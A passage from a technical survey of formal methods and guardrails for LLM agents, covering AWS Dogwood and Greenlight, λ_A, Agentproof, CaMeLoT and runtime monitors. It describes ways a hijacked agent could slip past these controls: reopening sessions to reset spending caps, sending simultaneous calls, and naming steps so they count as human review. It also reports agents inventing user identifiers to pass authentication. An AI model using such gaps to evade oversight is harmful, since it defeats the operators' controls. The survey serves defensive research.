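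AWS built this approach into Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that it released in August 2026. Dogwood rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions and their outcomes. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the Dogwood interpreter checks a rule's history condition against a record of past events and passes the result to Cedar as a context field. AgentCore Policy supports Dogwood, so the gateway can now enforce guards that depend on history, like the email assistant's, which Cedar cannot do alone. For example, a budget rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* blocks any transfer that would bring the total over the last five minutes to 3,000 or more, so it allows two transfers of 1,000 and blocks a third within that time.

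Customers who use Dogwood rules lose the proofs, because Cedar's analysis tools do not support conditions on history. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Dogwood rules work as monitors that check each call as it arrives, and nobody has shown in advance that a given set of rules prevents every bad sequence of calls.

The rules also depend on a trustworthy record. According to InfoQ, the operator of a Dogwood system has to ensure correct timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for tools and fields, durable storage, and strict separation between one customer's history and another's. AWS runs the system that keeps this record for AgentCore customers, but two weaknesses remain in how the rules use it.

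AWS's *Temporal policies* states that a rule covers only the events of the current session, and that the caller chooses the session's identifier. An agent that may pay out up to 1,000 dollars per session can issue two refunds of 499 dollars, open a new session and start again from zero. After five sessions it has paid out 4,990 dollars, as much as it would have without the cap. AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller. They are more useful if ordinary code sets the identifier and the language model cannot influence it. Even then, a rule covers at most the last 24 hours, and changing the rules ends all open sessions, so the next ones begin with an empty history.

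The other weakness is timing, because an agent can send several calls at once and the record stores each request and the tool's response as separate events. In an AWS example retold by InfoQ, an agent makes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up responses, all three go through because the total is still zero when the gateway checks each one, whereas if it adds up requests, the gateway blocks the third.

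One of AWS's sample rules seems to have the same flaw. It is meant to make an approval valid for only one transfer. Roughly, it permits a transfer if an approval has completed within the last hour and no transfer has completed since. If an agent sends two transfers together after one approval, neither has completed when the gateway checks them, so the rule as worded allows both. AWS advises agents to wait until the approval is on record before sending a transfer, but an agent that waits can still send two transfers together, and a hijacked agent would ignore the advice.

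Whether a model checker finds the flaw depends on how the modeller describes a transfer. If the modeller treats it as one step, the rule looks correct, because the first transfer always finishes before the second begins. If the modeller splits it into a request and a response, the checker returns the counterexample "approve, request, request". The gateway could close the gap by using up the approval when it allows the first transfer.

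### Greenlight and the return of sequences

In early December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that is supposed to analyse sequences of calls before an agent's rules take effect. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents and from logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. The customer can see which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. After approval, Greenlight installs the rules in the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox.

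In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that a solver searches every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as those that would let data leak. If this description is accurate, Greenlight checks commercial tool permissions as a model checker checks the email assistant, and it restores some of the analysis that customers give up when they write rules about history.

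Dickson also describes the limits set out in AWS's documentation. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling. Some checks end without a result. The access check covers only the gateway that the customer names, so it does not rule out the agent reaching a different one.

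That last limit, the condition of complete mediation, also applies to AgentCore Policy. AWS calls the gateway "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but says in the same text that enforcement covers only tool traffic that passes through the gateway. Greenlight partly addresses this by blocking all tools and network destinations that the customer has not approved. How well it works in practice is not yet known. Pogorelec names Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-software company LoanLogics among the early users, and both are still at the planning stage.

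## λ_A and Agentproof: checking agents as developers wrote them

Amazon's tools analyse the rules at a gateway, but not the agent behind it. Developers usually build that agent with a framework, a library that runs the agent loop. They often write part of the agent's definition in Python and the rest in a configuration file that names the language model, the tools and the maximum number of rounds. Two systems from 2026 check these definitions before the agent runs. λ_A treats a configuration file as a small program with reduction rules, while Agentproof extracts a graph of the agent's steps and searches it.

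### A loop with a limit of two

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, defines a typed lambda calculus for agents. A lambda calculus is a minimal programming language made of functions, in which λx. e is the function that takes an input x and returns e. A type states what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. Four of the language's eleven forms are enough to describe a simple agent:

| Form | Meaning |
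|---|---|
| `lam p θ` | calls the language model with instructions p and settings θ |
| `tool[f]` | runs the function f |
| `case` | picks a branch according to a label, such as the name of a tool |
| `fixₙ e` | repeats the body e for at most n rounds |

The bounded loop has two reduction rules, here slightly simplified:

```
fix₀ e v  →  v
fixₙ e v  →  e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v        if n > 0
```

If no rounds are left, the loop returns its input v. Otherwise the body runs once. The body's first argument is the rest of the loop, with one fewer round, and the body can call it to continue.

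Suppose an agent can read a file and send a message. Its body might be:

```
body  =  λs. λx. case model(x) of
             read  ⇒  s (tool[read] x)
             send  ⇒  s (tool[send] x)
             done  ⇒  x
```

Here s is the rest of the loop and x is the text so far, to which each tool adds its result. The expression model(x) stands for a model call followed by a parser that turns the reply into one of the three labels. With a limit of two and a request x₀, one possible run is:

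```
fix₂ body x₀
   →  fix₁ body (tool[read] x₀)      the reply selects "read"
   →  fix₁ body x₁                   x₁ contains the file
   →  fix₀ body (tool[send] x₁)      the reply selects "send"
   →  fix₀ body x₂                   the message has gone out
   →  x₂                             no rounds left
```

The arrows skip steps that only substitute values. If the first reply had selected "done", the loop would have returned x₀ immediately.

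### What the types guarantee

Liu proves that λ_A is type-safe, meaning that a well-typed term either produces a result of the right type or stops at a failed output check that the developer added. Liu also proves that a loop with limit n ends within n rounds if every model call and tool call returns. Liu verified the core results in Coq, a proof checker.

The proofs assume that tools always return, but a real service can hang. They treat the language model as an oracle, an outside source that returns some string. They also cover only temperature zero, where Liu assumes the model always gives the same reply to the same input. Of the configurations in Liu's survey that state a temperature, 72 per cent set it to 0.3 or lower, but replies can still vary at 0.3. This variation makes little difference to termination, since the proof only requires each call to return something. The parser, however,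 has to map every possible reply to a listed label, because the model returns free text and `case` requires a label from its list.

Type safety does not cover which tool the model chooses. Reading and sending both take a string and return a string, so they have the same type. The run above is well typed and ends on time even if a hijacked model sends a confidential file to a stranger.

The limit of n rounds also depends on the body calling the rest of the loop at most once per round, which the paper's proof assumes. The agent above meets this condition, but the grammar also allows a body that calls the rest of the loop twice, such as λs. λx. s (s x). With a limit of 2 that body runs three times, and with a limit of 20 it runs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 times, though it still terminates. Liu calculates that an agent with 20 rounds and a price of one cent per model call can spend at most 20 cents,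 which is right only for bodies that meet the condition.

The paper's overview says that `fix₀`, a loop with a limit of zero, gets stuck, but the reduction rule, the termination proof and the justification of a related check all have it return its input. The rule must be the intended version. If `fix₀` got stuck, every agent that used up its rounds would too, and type safety would be false because it allows no stuck terms except failed output checks.

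However, a caller that receives x₂ under this rule cannot tell whether the agent finished or ran out of rounds. Some frameworks do make this distinction. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds its limit (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Do Not Stop*).

### 835 configuration files

Liu also built a lint tool, a program that flags likely mistakes without running the code, and applied it to 835 agent configurations from GitHub. It found that 786 (94.1 per cent) were structurally incomplete, meaning that the file alone does not make a complete λ_A term. The most common gaps were a missing tool for ending the loop (483 files) and missing instructions for the model (282).

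An agent can work even if its file is incomplete. More than half of the files, 441, belong to CrewAI, a framework whose users define tools in Python, so these files lack tools by design. Of the 483 files without an ending tool, 300 rely on the framework to stop the agent and 95 set a limit on rounds. The lint tool found no stopping mechanism in the other 88.

Liu checked how often the errors were real by comparing a random sample of 50, all from frameworks other than CrewAI, with the code in their repositories. In 27 cases the setting was missing everywhere, which gives a precision of 54 per cent. In the other 23 it was in the Python code or an environment variable. When the tool also read the Python code, it dismissed 22 of the 23 false alarms, and its precision rose to 96 per cent. On a sample of 175 findings, precision was 100 per cent. But 75 of those findings came from CrewAI files,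 and for these Liu inferred the correct answer from how the framework works, without inspecting each file.

Liu proves that every error the lint tool reports is a genuine defect in the λ_A term. This is compatible with the sample's precision of 54 per cent, which was based on defects in the agent itself. Nobody has proved that translating a configuration file into a term preserves the agent's behaviour. Such a proof would need a formal definition of what the files mean, and none exists.

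Hou and colleagues got a different result for endless loops by analysing the code itself. They searched 6,549 agent repositories for loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects (0.7 per cent of the repositories). The tool may have missed others.

One of the confirmed loops is in the open-source project bisheng. It calls the model again whenever the model's reply includes a tool request, and each web search adds two messages to the history sent with the next call. Only the model can end the loop. In λ_A terms, the `case` has a "done" branch but the `fix` has no limit n. A hijacked model can avoid "done" forever, so a tool for ending the loop cannot replace a limit. The limit must also be inside the path that repeats, and Hou and colleagues warn that developers sometimes place it outside.

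### Agentic Redux: checking the state after each proposal

λ_A runs whichever tool the label selects. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, builds a check on each action into the reduction rules of an architecture called Agentic Redux. Several agents share one state, and each has a role that determines which part of the state it can read. Only a central component, the meta-agent, can change the state. It is ordinary code that checks a list of invariants, conditions that must hold in every state. The two main rules are, in outline:

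```
coordinate          →  (r, a)        the agent in role r proposes action a
adjudicate (r, a)   →  approved      if all invariants hold after a
                    →  rejected or escalated to a human     otherwise
```

The first rule leaves the state unchanged. Under the second, the meta-agent computes the state the action would produce, checks every invariant on it, and adopts that state only if all of them hold.

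In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each checks only its own spending, together they may exceed the budget, like the simultaneous transfers in AWS's example. The meta-agent prevents this by handling one proposal at a time.

The main theorem is that invariants that hold at the start also hold in every reachable state, whatever the language models propose and in whatever order. The proof is by induction, like Gu and Zhu's, and works because approval is the only step that changes the state and it includes the check. A language model wrote about 90 per cent of the proof appendix, and Sterling reviewed the proofs by hand. The induction is short enough for a reader to verify.

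The typing rules restrict actions by role less than they appear to. Sterling notes that they do not require an action to belong to the role it is paired with. The definition of an agent assumes that it does. The meta-agent cannot catch a mismatch, because its decision does not take the role as an input and the invariants apply only to the resulting state. If a hijacked billing agent proposes an action reserved for the agent that orders lab tests, the meta-agent will approve it as long as the resulting state looks acceptable. To prevent this, the harness has to check that the action belongs to the role before the proposal reaches the meta-agent.

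A human who handles an escalated proposal may also adopt a state that violates the invariants. The theorem therefore holds only if every human decision on an escalated proposal preserves them. The log records which invariants the human's choice broke, so an auditor can find these cases later.

### A human gate on a small graph

Some frameworks let developers fix the order of an agent's steps as a graph. The language model writes text within a step, but the framework allows only the transitions in the graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK. A general model checker could search the same graphs, but someone would first have to rewrite each one in the checker's language, which takes about 60 lines for an email workflow with eight nodes.

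Each node has a type, such as model call, tool, router or human. Agentproof looks for dead ends and checks that an exit remains reachable from every reachable node. The second check resembles the email assistant's condition, AG EF sent. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Agentproof returns the path from the start to the draft, where the run gets stuck.

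Its human-gate check has two versions. The default only tests whether the graph contains a human node anywhere. An optional, stricter version tests whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through one. The following constructed workflow shows the difference:

```
start → classify → router
router → draft_reply → human_review → send → end
router → urgent_reply → send
```

The default check passes because `human_review` exists. For the stricter check, Agentproof deletes all human nodes and searches from the start for the sensitive tool, here `send`. It still finds a path, `start → classify → router → urgent_reply → send`, and returns it as a counterexample. If the developer redirects `urgent_reply` to `human_review`, the search reaches five nodes but not `send`, so the stricter check passes.

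This proves only that a run visits the review step before it first sends. The graph does not record whether the reviewer said yes, or to which message. It also does not prevent a second message. Suppose the developer adds a loop for reminders:

```
send → follow_up → send
```

The stricter check still passes because no run can reach the loop without a review. But a run can now send any number of reminders after a single review. The approval gate that accepted "approve, deploy, deploy" had the same flaw.

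### Searching the graph together with a policy

Agentproof can detect the reminder loop by combining the graph with an automaton for the policy. An automaton is a small LTS that reads the events of a run and changes state accordingly. Xavier and colleagues compile rules from a simple language with seven forms. One of them, `a -> F b`, requires b to occur after a before a can occur again. With `send` for a and `review` for b, its automaton has three states:

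- *idle* —send→ *waiting*
- *waiting* —review→ *idle*
- *waiting* —send→ *violated*

Other events leave the state unchanged. The product of the graph and the automaton has pairs as its states, each made of a graph node and an automaton state. A step in the product follows an edge of the graph and updates the automaton according to the new node. Agentproof searches all pairs it can reach and reports a violation if it finds one that contains *violated*. For the workflow with reminders, the relevant part of the search is:

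```
(human_review, idle) → (send, waiting) → (follow_up, waiting) → (send, violated)
```

The workflow has nine nodes, so there are at most 9 × 3 = 27 pairs. Together, this search and the stricter human-gate check require a review before the first message and a new review before each later one.

Either check alone would be too weak, and so is at least one of Agentproof's sample policies. That policy, `deploy -> F approve`, is meant to require approval for deployments. In the automaton Xavier and colleagues define, a run that deploys once and never gets approval ends in *waiting*, which is not a violation. An approval that arrives after the deployment also satisfies the rule. The proof that Agentproof misses no violation is about the automaton, so it does not rule out such mistakes.

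Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, including known mistakes on purpose. Five of the 18 (27.8 per cent) had structural defects, and ten (55.6 per cent) failed the default human-gate check. The researchers stress that the results show what Agentproof can detect, not how common these problems are in deployed agents. Some of the ten workflows arguably need no human gate because they do nothing risky.

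The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. The 18 workflows had only 5 to 12 nodes each, and the largest product had 24 states. Agentproof avoids state explosion because its graph leaves out data, such as which files the agent has read. It can therefore raise false alarms, because it treats every branch as possible even when a router's conditions exclude it. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

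The proof also depends on a correct graph. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human node by the word "human" in its name. It would misclassify a review step called `manager_approval` as a model call and raise a false alarm. Worse, it would count a step called `human_summary` as a review even if that step consults nobody. Agentproof is also supposed to catch workflows that an attacker has edited, but the attacker could name a step so that it counts as a review.

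Its extractors made no other errors in 27 tests, but those tests used simplified stand-ins for framework objects, and real code is harder to analyse. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, recovered graphs from the source code of 5,399 agent projects. On a sample of 60 projects, their tool completed 59, whereas an older tool failed on 29. They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but had triggered no warning, and their tool had missed a risk in nine. The causes included tools that the program attaches only at run time and control code that developers had written themselves instead of using the framework's functions.

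### One node with all the tools

Many agents have no fixed order of steps. Their graph has one node for the language model and one for the tools, with edges in both directions, and the model chooses a tool in each round. Wang and colleagues point out that static analysis, which examines code without running it, has to allow for every possible choice.

If the email assistant has this form, its tool node contains `read_mail`, `read_file` and `send`, and the graph allows them in any order. The stricter human-gate check fails because a path reaches `send` without passing through a human node. It fails even if the harness blocks every dangerous message, because the graph doesn't include the harness's facts t, s and a. The developer could put a human node before the tool node, but then the user would have to approve every read too. If each tool had its own node, the developer could require approval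 only for `send`, but the user would still have to approve harmless messages that the guard from the email example lets through. In CaMeLoT, by contrast, the model writes a plan first, which gives a checker a definite order of calls to examine.

A node with several tools can also hide violations. In Xavier and colleagues' definition, each node contributes one event to the automaton, covering all the node's tools. Suppose a node offers both `send` and a tool that requests a review. Under a literal reading, every visit to the node counts as both a message and a review, so the automaton for `send -> F review` never leaves *idle*. But the model can call `send` twice in a row and never request a review. The search has to treat each tool as a separate branch to catch this.

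Some frameworks also allow the graph to change during a run, for instance when an agent joins a team. In the corrected workflow, a new edge from `urgent_reply` to `send` would bypass the review, and the earlier proof would no longer apply. Xavier and colleagues suggest either forbidding such changes or rechecking the graph after each one. Agentproof does not yet recheck automatically, though its checks are fast enough. Each recheck would have to search from the current node and automaton state as well as from the start node, because the run may have reached its current node by an edge that no longer exists, or may have sent a message and now need a review before sending another. The search would also have to finish before the agent takes its next step.

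## CaMeLoT: model-checking a plan before it runs

Unlike a graph that changes during a run, a plan fixed in advance doesn't need rechecking. CaMeL, Google DeepMind's 2025 defence against prompt injection, has a language model write its whole plan as a program, which ordinary software then executes exactly as written. CaMeLoT, from September 2026, adds a model checker that searches the plan before any tool runs.

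### A planner that never reads the mail

CaMeL builds on a design with two language models that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One, the planner, receives only the user's trusted request and decides which tools to use. The other, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable, which the planner can refer to by name without seeing the content.

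*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that CaMeL's developers found in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner produces a correct plan to send the document to the address in the notes. But the quarantined model extracts that address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead.

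To fix this, CaMeL runs the plan in its own interpreter. The planner writes in a restricted version of Python, and the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from untrusted data also counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or blocks the call based on the tool, its arguments and these records. One policy blocks a password change unless the new password came from a trusted source. For Bob's document, a policy could allow known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

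Under this design, planted text cannot add a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such agents, concludes that planted text can only make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. A modeller who checks a finished plan therefore no longer needs the one-state component that can propose any call at any time. Only the content of the answers remains unknown, but it can still do harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that an email drafted by the quarantined model could contain hidden private data, or new injections aimed at the user's colleagues.

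CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, as Cedar rules do. Nikolaou and colleagues, who developed CaMeLoT, give the example of an agent in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts. The agent must get approval before it isolates a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL detects the problem only when the run reaches the isolation step, after every earlier tool has run. A rule that each incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated is even harder to enforce this way, because no single call violates it.

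### Three calls, five states

CaMeLoT checks the plan before the interpreter starts. It parses the Python code, turns each call, assignment, branch and loop into a few states, and labels each state with yes/no facts about which tool the plan is calling, which tools it has already called, and whether each argument is trusted. Constants in the plan count as trusted. Tool outputs generally count as untrusted, and so do the quarantined model's answers. A computed value is untrusted if any of its inputs is.

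Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a plan of three calls, here slightly shortened:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email    = query_ai_assistant("Extract Bob's email", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The second call goes to the quarantined model. The plan becomes an LTS with five states in a row:

| State | Call | What CaMeLoT knows |
|---|---|---|
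| INIT | none | the plan has called nothing yet |
| s₀ | `read_channel_messages` | the messages are untrusted |
| s₁ | `query_ai_assistant` | `email` is tainted |
| s₂ | `send_direct_message` | the recipient is tainted |
| DONE | none | the plan has finished |

The policy is that the agent may send direct messages only to trusted recipients:

```
AG (call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted)
```

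CaMeLoT passes the LTS and the rule to nuXmv, which FBK's *The nuXmv model checker* describes as a symbolic checker for finite and infinite systems. The rule fails in s₂, where the plan sends a message to a tainted recipient, and nuXmv returns the path INIT, s₀, s₁, s₂ as the counterexample. (Other systems, such as Soteria, check plans with a theorem prover instead.)

CaMeLoT then describes the broken rule and the path in plain language and asks the planner for a new plan. It repeats this until a plan passes or it reaches the attempt limit. Because no tool has run yet, there is nothing to undo, and the feedback cannot contain text that an attacker planted in the messages.

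A good repair would take Bob's address from a source the operator trusts, such as a staff directory. If there is no such source, the planner can still satisfy the rule by making up an address and writing it into the plan, because constants count as trusted. Agents did something similar in an experiment described by Dantas and colleagues. A monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, mainly because they invented user identifiers to get past authentication. Nikolaou and colleagues do not report how often CaMeLoT's repairs succeed, or how often a repaired plan still does what the user wanted.

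Taint can also miss an attacker's influence when a plan branches. Consider this constructed plan:

```
if answer == "yes":
    send_direct_message("alice", report)
else:
    send_direct_message("bob", report)
```

If `answer` comes from the quarantined model, an attacker can choose which of the two recipients gets the report. The rule still holds on both branches because both recipients are constants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a related leak, in which the branch a plan takes reveals the content of private notes. It concludes that labels that follow data but not branches do not protect every plan.

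### Loops without a count

A plan may loop over all the messages in a mailbox, and nobody knows how many there are until it runs. Counting the rounds would require new states for each one, without limit, so CaMeLoT includes the loop body only once. Each time the model reaches the start of the loop, it can either enter the body or leave. The number of states stays finite because the facts attached to them are all yes/no. Runs over three messages and over three thousand follow paths through the same few states, so a safety property that holds in this model holds for any number of rounds. CaMeLoT treats an `if` the same way, dropping its condition and allowing both branches.

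Like any over-approximation, this one can raise false alarms, so CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan. Here is a constructed example:

```
for host in ["pc-17", "pc-18"]:
    confirm_host(host)
isolate_host("pc-17")
```

Every run of this program confirms both computers before it isolates one. But the model can skip the loop and go directly to `isolate_host`, so the checker reports an isolation without confirmation. The planner could fix this by writing out the two confirmations without a loop. Nikolaou and colleagues expect that a false alarm will often need just one round of repair, which uses few resources compared with running an agent.

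The model can also stay in the loop forever, which is a problem for "eventually" properties. A Python loop over a fixed list always ends, but without a fairness assumption like those for the email assistant, the checker would reject every plan that has a loop before a required step.

For properties that begin with E ("on some path"), CaMeLoT can instead accept a plan that it should reject. If a required call is in a branch whose condition is never true, CaMeLoT ignores the condition, finds a path to the call, and accepts the plan.

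### 97 tasks without an attacker

Nikolaou and colleagues first tested how much of CaMeL's protection they could reproduce before execution. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in four simulated settings, including a bank and an office. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for these settings. The other six depend on facts that aren't available before the run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

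They then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with no prompt injections. They allowed repair only to replace Python operations that CaMeLoT does not support. The planner was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems allowed the plan, and it did what the user asked | 42 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it did not do what the user asked | 22 |
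| Only CaMeLoT passed the task | 9 |
| Only CaMeL passed the task | 7 |

Excluding the 22 tasks that failed under both systems, CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed on 59 of the remaining 75. Most of the 16 disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a call based on facts known only at run time. Of the seven tasks that only CaMeL passed, six were in the office setting. In that setting, CaMeLoT could only partly reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for 13 of 14 functions that read data, and it treats anything uncertain as tainted, which may explain its extra blocking.

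These results measure agreement and usefulness, not resistance to attack. No attacker was present, so all 17 plans that both systems blocked were attempts to carry out a legitimate request. CaMeLoT is meant to run before CaMeL, so a plan has to pass both. On these figures, only 42 of the 97 tasks (43 per cent) would have ended as the user intended. Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger planner to reduce the 22 failures, but it would not help when the policies forbid the request itself.

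A second experiment tested rules about whole plans. The researchers wrote seven rules and a safe plan for the security operations centre, then made seven versions of the plan that each broke one rule. In one, the agent isolated a computer before confirming it was the right one, and in another it opened a ticket and never closed it. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL that only tracked taint caught one, in which the agent blocked an internet address taken from a language model's output. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond CaMeL, so the comparison shows what CaMeL's policies cannot express, but not how often that matters.

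In four other tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans from requests that were likely to cause mistakes. In one, the user said that time was short and told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught the unsafe plan in all four. Here the danger came from the user, whom CaMeL trusts, so tracking untrusted data could not have revealed it.

### An approval that nobody gave

Nikolaou and colleagues describe rule S2 as "Human approval before strong action". Its formula is:

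```
AG ((call_isolate_host ∨ call_block_ip ∨ call_disable_account)
      → request_ir_approval_called)
```

The last fact becomes true as soon as the plan calls the tool that requests approval from the incident response team, whatever the team replies. The plan that the researchers use as their safe example ends like this, with the arguments simplified:

```
request_ir_approval(ticket)
isolate_host(host)
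resolve_incident(ticket)
```

The plan does not use the reply. If the team refuses and the tool returns "no", the interpreter goes on to the next line and isolates the computer, and S2 still holds. The plan would be safe if the tool stopped the run after a refusal, but CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so its proof does not cover what the tool does after a refusal.

Adding a test of the reply to the plan would make the agent safer, but CaMeLoT could not confirm it. Compare these two constructed endings:

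```
if reply == "yes": isolate_host(host)
if reply == "no":  isolate_host(host)
```

CaMeLoT drops the conditions, so both plans produce the same LTS, and every formula gives the same result for both. To distinguish them, the model would need two outcomes for the request, like `ask_yes` and `ask_no` in the email assistant, and would have to keep any condition that depends on the outcome. The checker could then reject the researchers' safe plan with the counterexample "request, refusal, isolate". Even then, a "yes" might concern a different incident or be out of date. As future work, Nikolaou and colleagues suggest describing what each tool guarantees about its result.

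Adding refusals to the model would also expose a conflict between two of the seven rules. S3 requires AF call_isolate_host, meaning that every path eventually isolates the computer. It is meant to catch attackers who persuade the agent to do nothing. But if the team refuses to approve the isolation, S3 still requires it and the intended version of S2 forbids it, so no plan that asks for approval could satisfy both. S3 would need an exception for refusals. It would also need one for false alarms, because it currently rejects any plan that isolates the computer only if the alert turns out to be real.

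### From plain language to formulas

Experts wrote the formula S2, but it expresses less than its description does. If a language model writes the formulas, such gaps may become more common.

The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports that 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into the planning language PDDL are correct. Both figures come from one benchmark, *Planetarium* by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). The lower figure is for GPT-4o, given only the task and the domain's definition, and the higher is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on such translations. Of GPT-4o's outputs, 96.1 per cent were readable PDDL and 94.4 per cent described a solvable problem, but most described a different problem from the one in the text.

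The benchmark covers only three toy domains, such as stacking blocks, and many of the errors came from adding object types that the domain did not use. Dantas and colleagues give the figures their lowest grade of certainty. Models have also improved at finding plans, which is related to translating descriptions but is a different task. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning problems, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner.

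Two studies from 2026 test translation into LTL, which is closer to what CaMeLoT needs. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,475 generated formulas, each described in English in four ways, and uses software to check whether a model's translation is logically equivalent to the original. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69 per cent right and GPT-5.5 got 67 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and some were far longer than a typical permission rule, so models may do better on simple policies.

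But a short rule can still be hard to translate. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2. The two worst results were for rules about permission. One rule allows only the person who started a call to talk, while others may only listen. The models translated it correctly 27 per cent of the time, and often left out one half of it when they failed. The other rule allows manual override except under two conditions, and the models translated it correctly 17 per cent of the time.

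The usual mistake in the override rule was to reverse an implication. Applied to the email assistant, the rule "the agent may send unless t and s both hold" would become the first of these formulas instead of the second:

```
wrong:  G (¬(t ∧ s) → sending_allowed)
right:  G (send → ¬(t ∧ s))
```

The wrong formula says when the harness must allow sending, but never when it must refuse. A harness that allows everything satisfies it.

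CaMeLoT reduces this risk by having the language model turn the user's request into one of ten templates, such as "b only after a", instead of writing a formula. Ordinary code then checks that the named tools exist and produces the CTL formula, in this case AG(call_b → a_called), with the implication in the right direction. The language model can still choose the wrong template or swap a and b.

When Nikolaou and colleagues let models write CTL directly, all of GPT-4.1 nano's formulas were valid and used known names in 12 of 97 tasks, compared with 96 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With templates, Haiku succeeded in all 97. This test covered only form and names, not meaning. In another test, Haiku identified exactly the right set of required actions, such as sending a message, for 85 of the 97 tasks. This is closer to a test of meaning, but it does not show whether the formulas put the actions in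 the right order or under the right conditions. The researchers compared whole formulas with handwritten ones in 20 cases that they had prepared themselves. All 20 matched, and the formulas accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one.

One of their examples shows how a condition can get lost. The user asks the agent to check recent transactions and, if something looks suspicious, to change the password. CaMeLoT produces:

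```
AG (call_get_most_recent_transactions → EF call_update_password)
```

This requires only that a password change remains possible after the check. A plan that changes the password every time satisfies it, and so does one that changes it only when nothing looks suspicious. None of the ten templates can express the user's condition unless the model of the plan includes a fact for "suspicious".

Bayat and colleagues add a safeguard that could help here. Ordinary code translates the finished formula back into English by fixed rules, and the user has to confirm the translation before the system uses the formula. For the password rule, the user would read roughly "whenever the agent has fetched the transactions, it can still change the password", and might notice that the word "suspicious" is missing.

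## Temporal monitors tested on recorded attacks

CaMeLoT needs a complete plan before the first tool call, but many agents choose each call only after reading the result of the previous one. A monitor can still check such an agent during a run and block any call that would break a rule, a technique called runtime verification. A model checker examines every run of a formal model in advance, whereas a monitor examines only the calls the real agent has made so far and the one it proposes next.

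### One call at a time

A monitor repeats four steps:

1. The harness hands over the proposed call and its arguments before executing anything.
2. The monitor adds the call to the trace of the run so far.
3. It evaluates every rule on this longer trace.
4. If all rules hold, the harness executes the call. If not, the harness refuses it and the monitor removes it from the trace.

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor of this kind for data-protection law. One of its rules covers the right to erasure. After a customer's erasure request, the agent must never mention that customer again:

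```
for every customer s:   G ( erasure(s) → G ¬mentions(s) )
```

Because s is a variable, this one rule covers all customers. A monitor cannot look ahead, so Kahani and colleagues turn the rule into a pattern that looks back and signals a violation:

```
mentions(s)  and  once erasure(s)
```

"Once" means "at some earlier point". In the paper's example, the ninth event of a run is the erasure of Alice's data, and the eleventh would disclose her email address. The pattern matches with s = Alice, so the monitor blocks the eleventh event. For this rule, the monitor only has to store which customers have asked for erasure.

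The monitor doesn't need a list of the language model's states, because it reacts only to calls the model proposes. It still needs complete mediation.

The drawback of temporal monitors is that they detect problems late. Suppose a user asks an agent to move them to a later flight, and the agent cancels the old booking first. If a spending rule then blocks the new ticket, the user has no flight. A model checker with a formal model of the task could have found this dead end before the cancellation.

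### What a monitor can enforce

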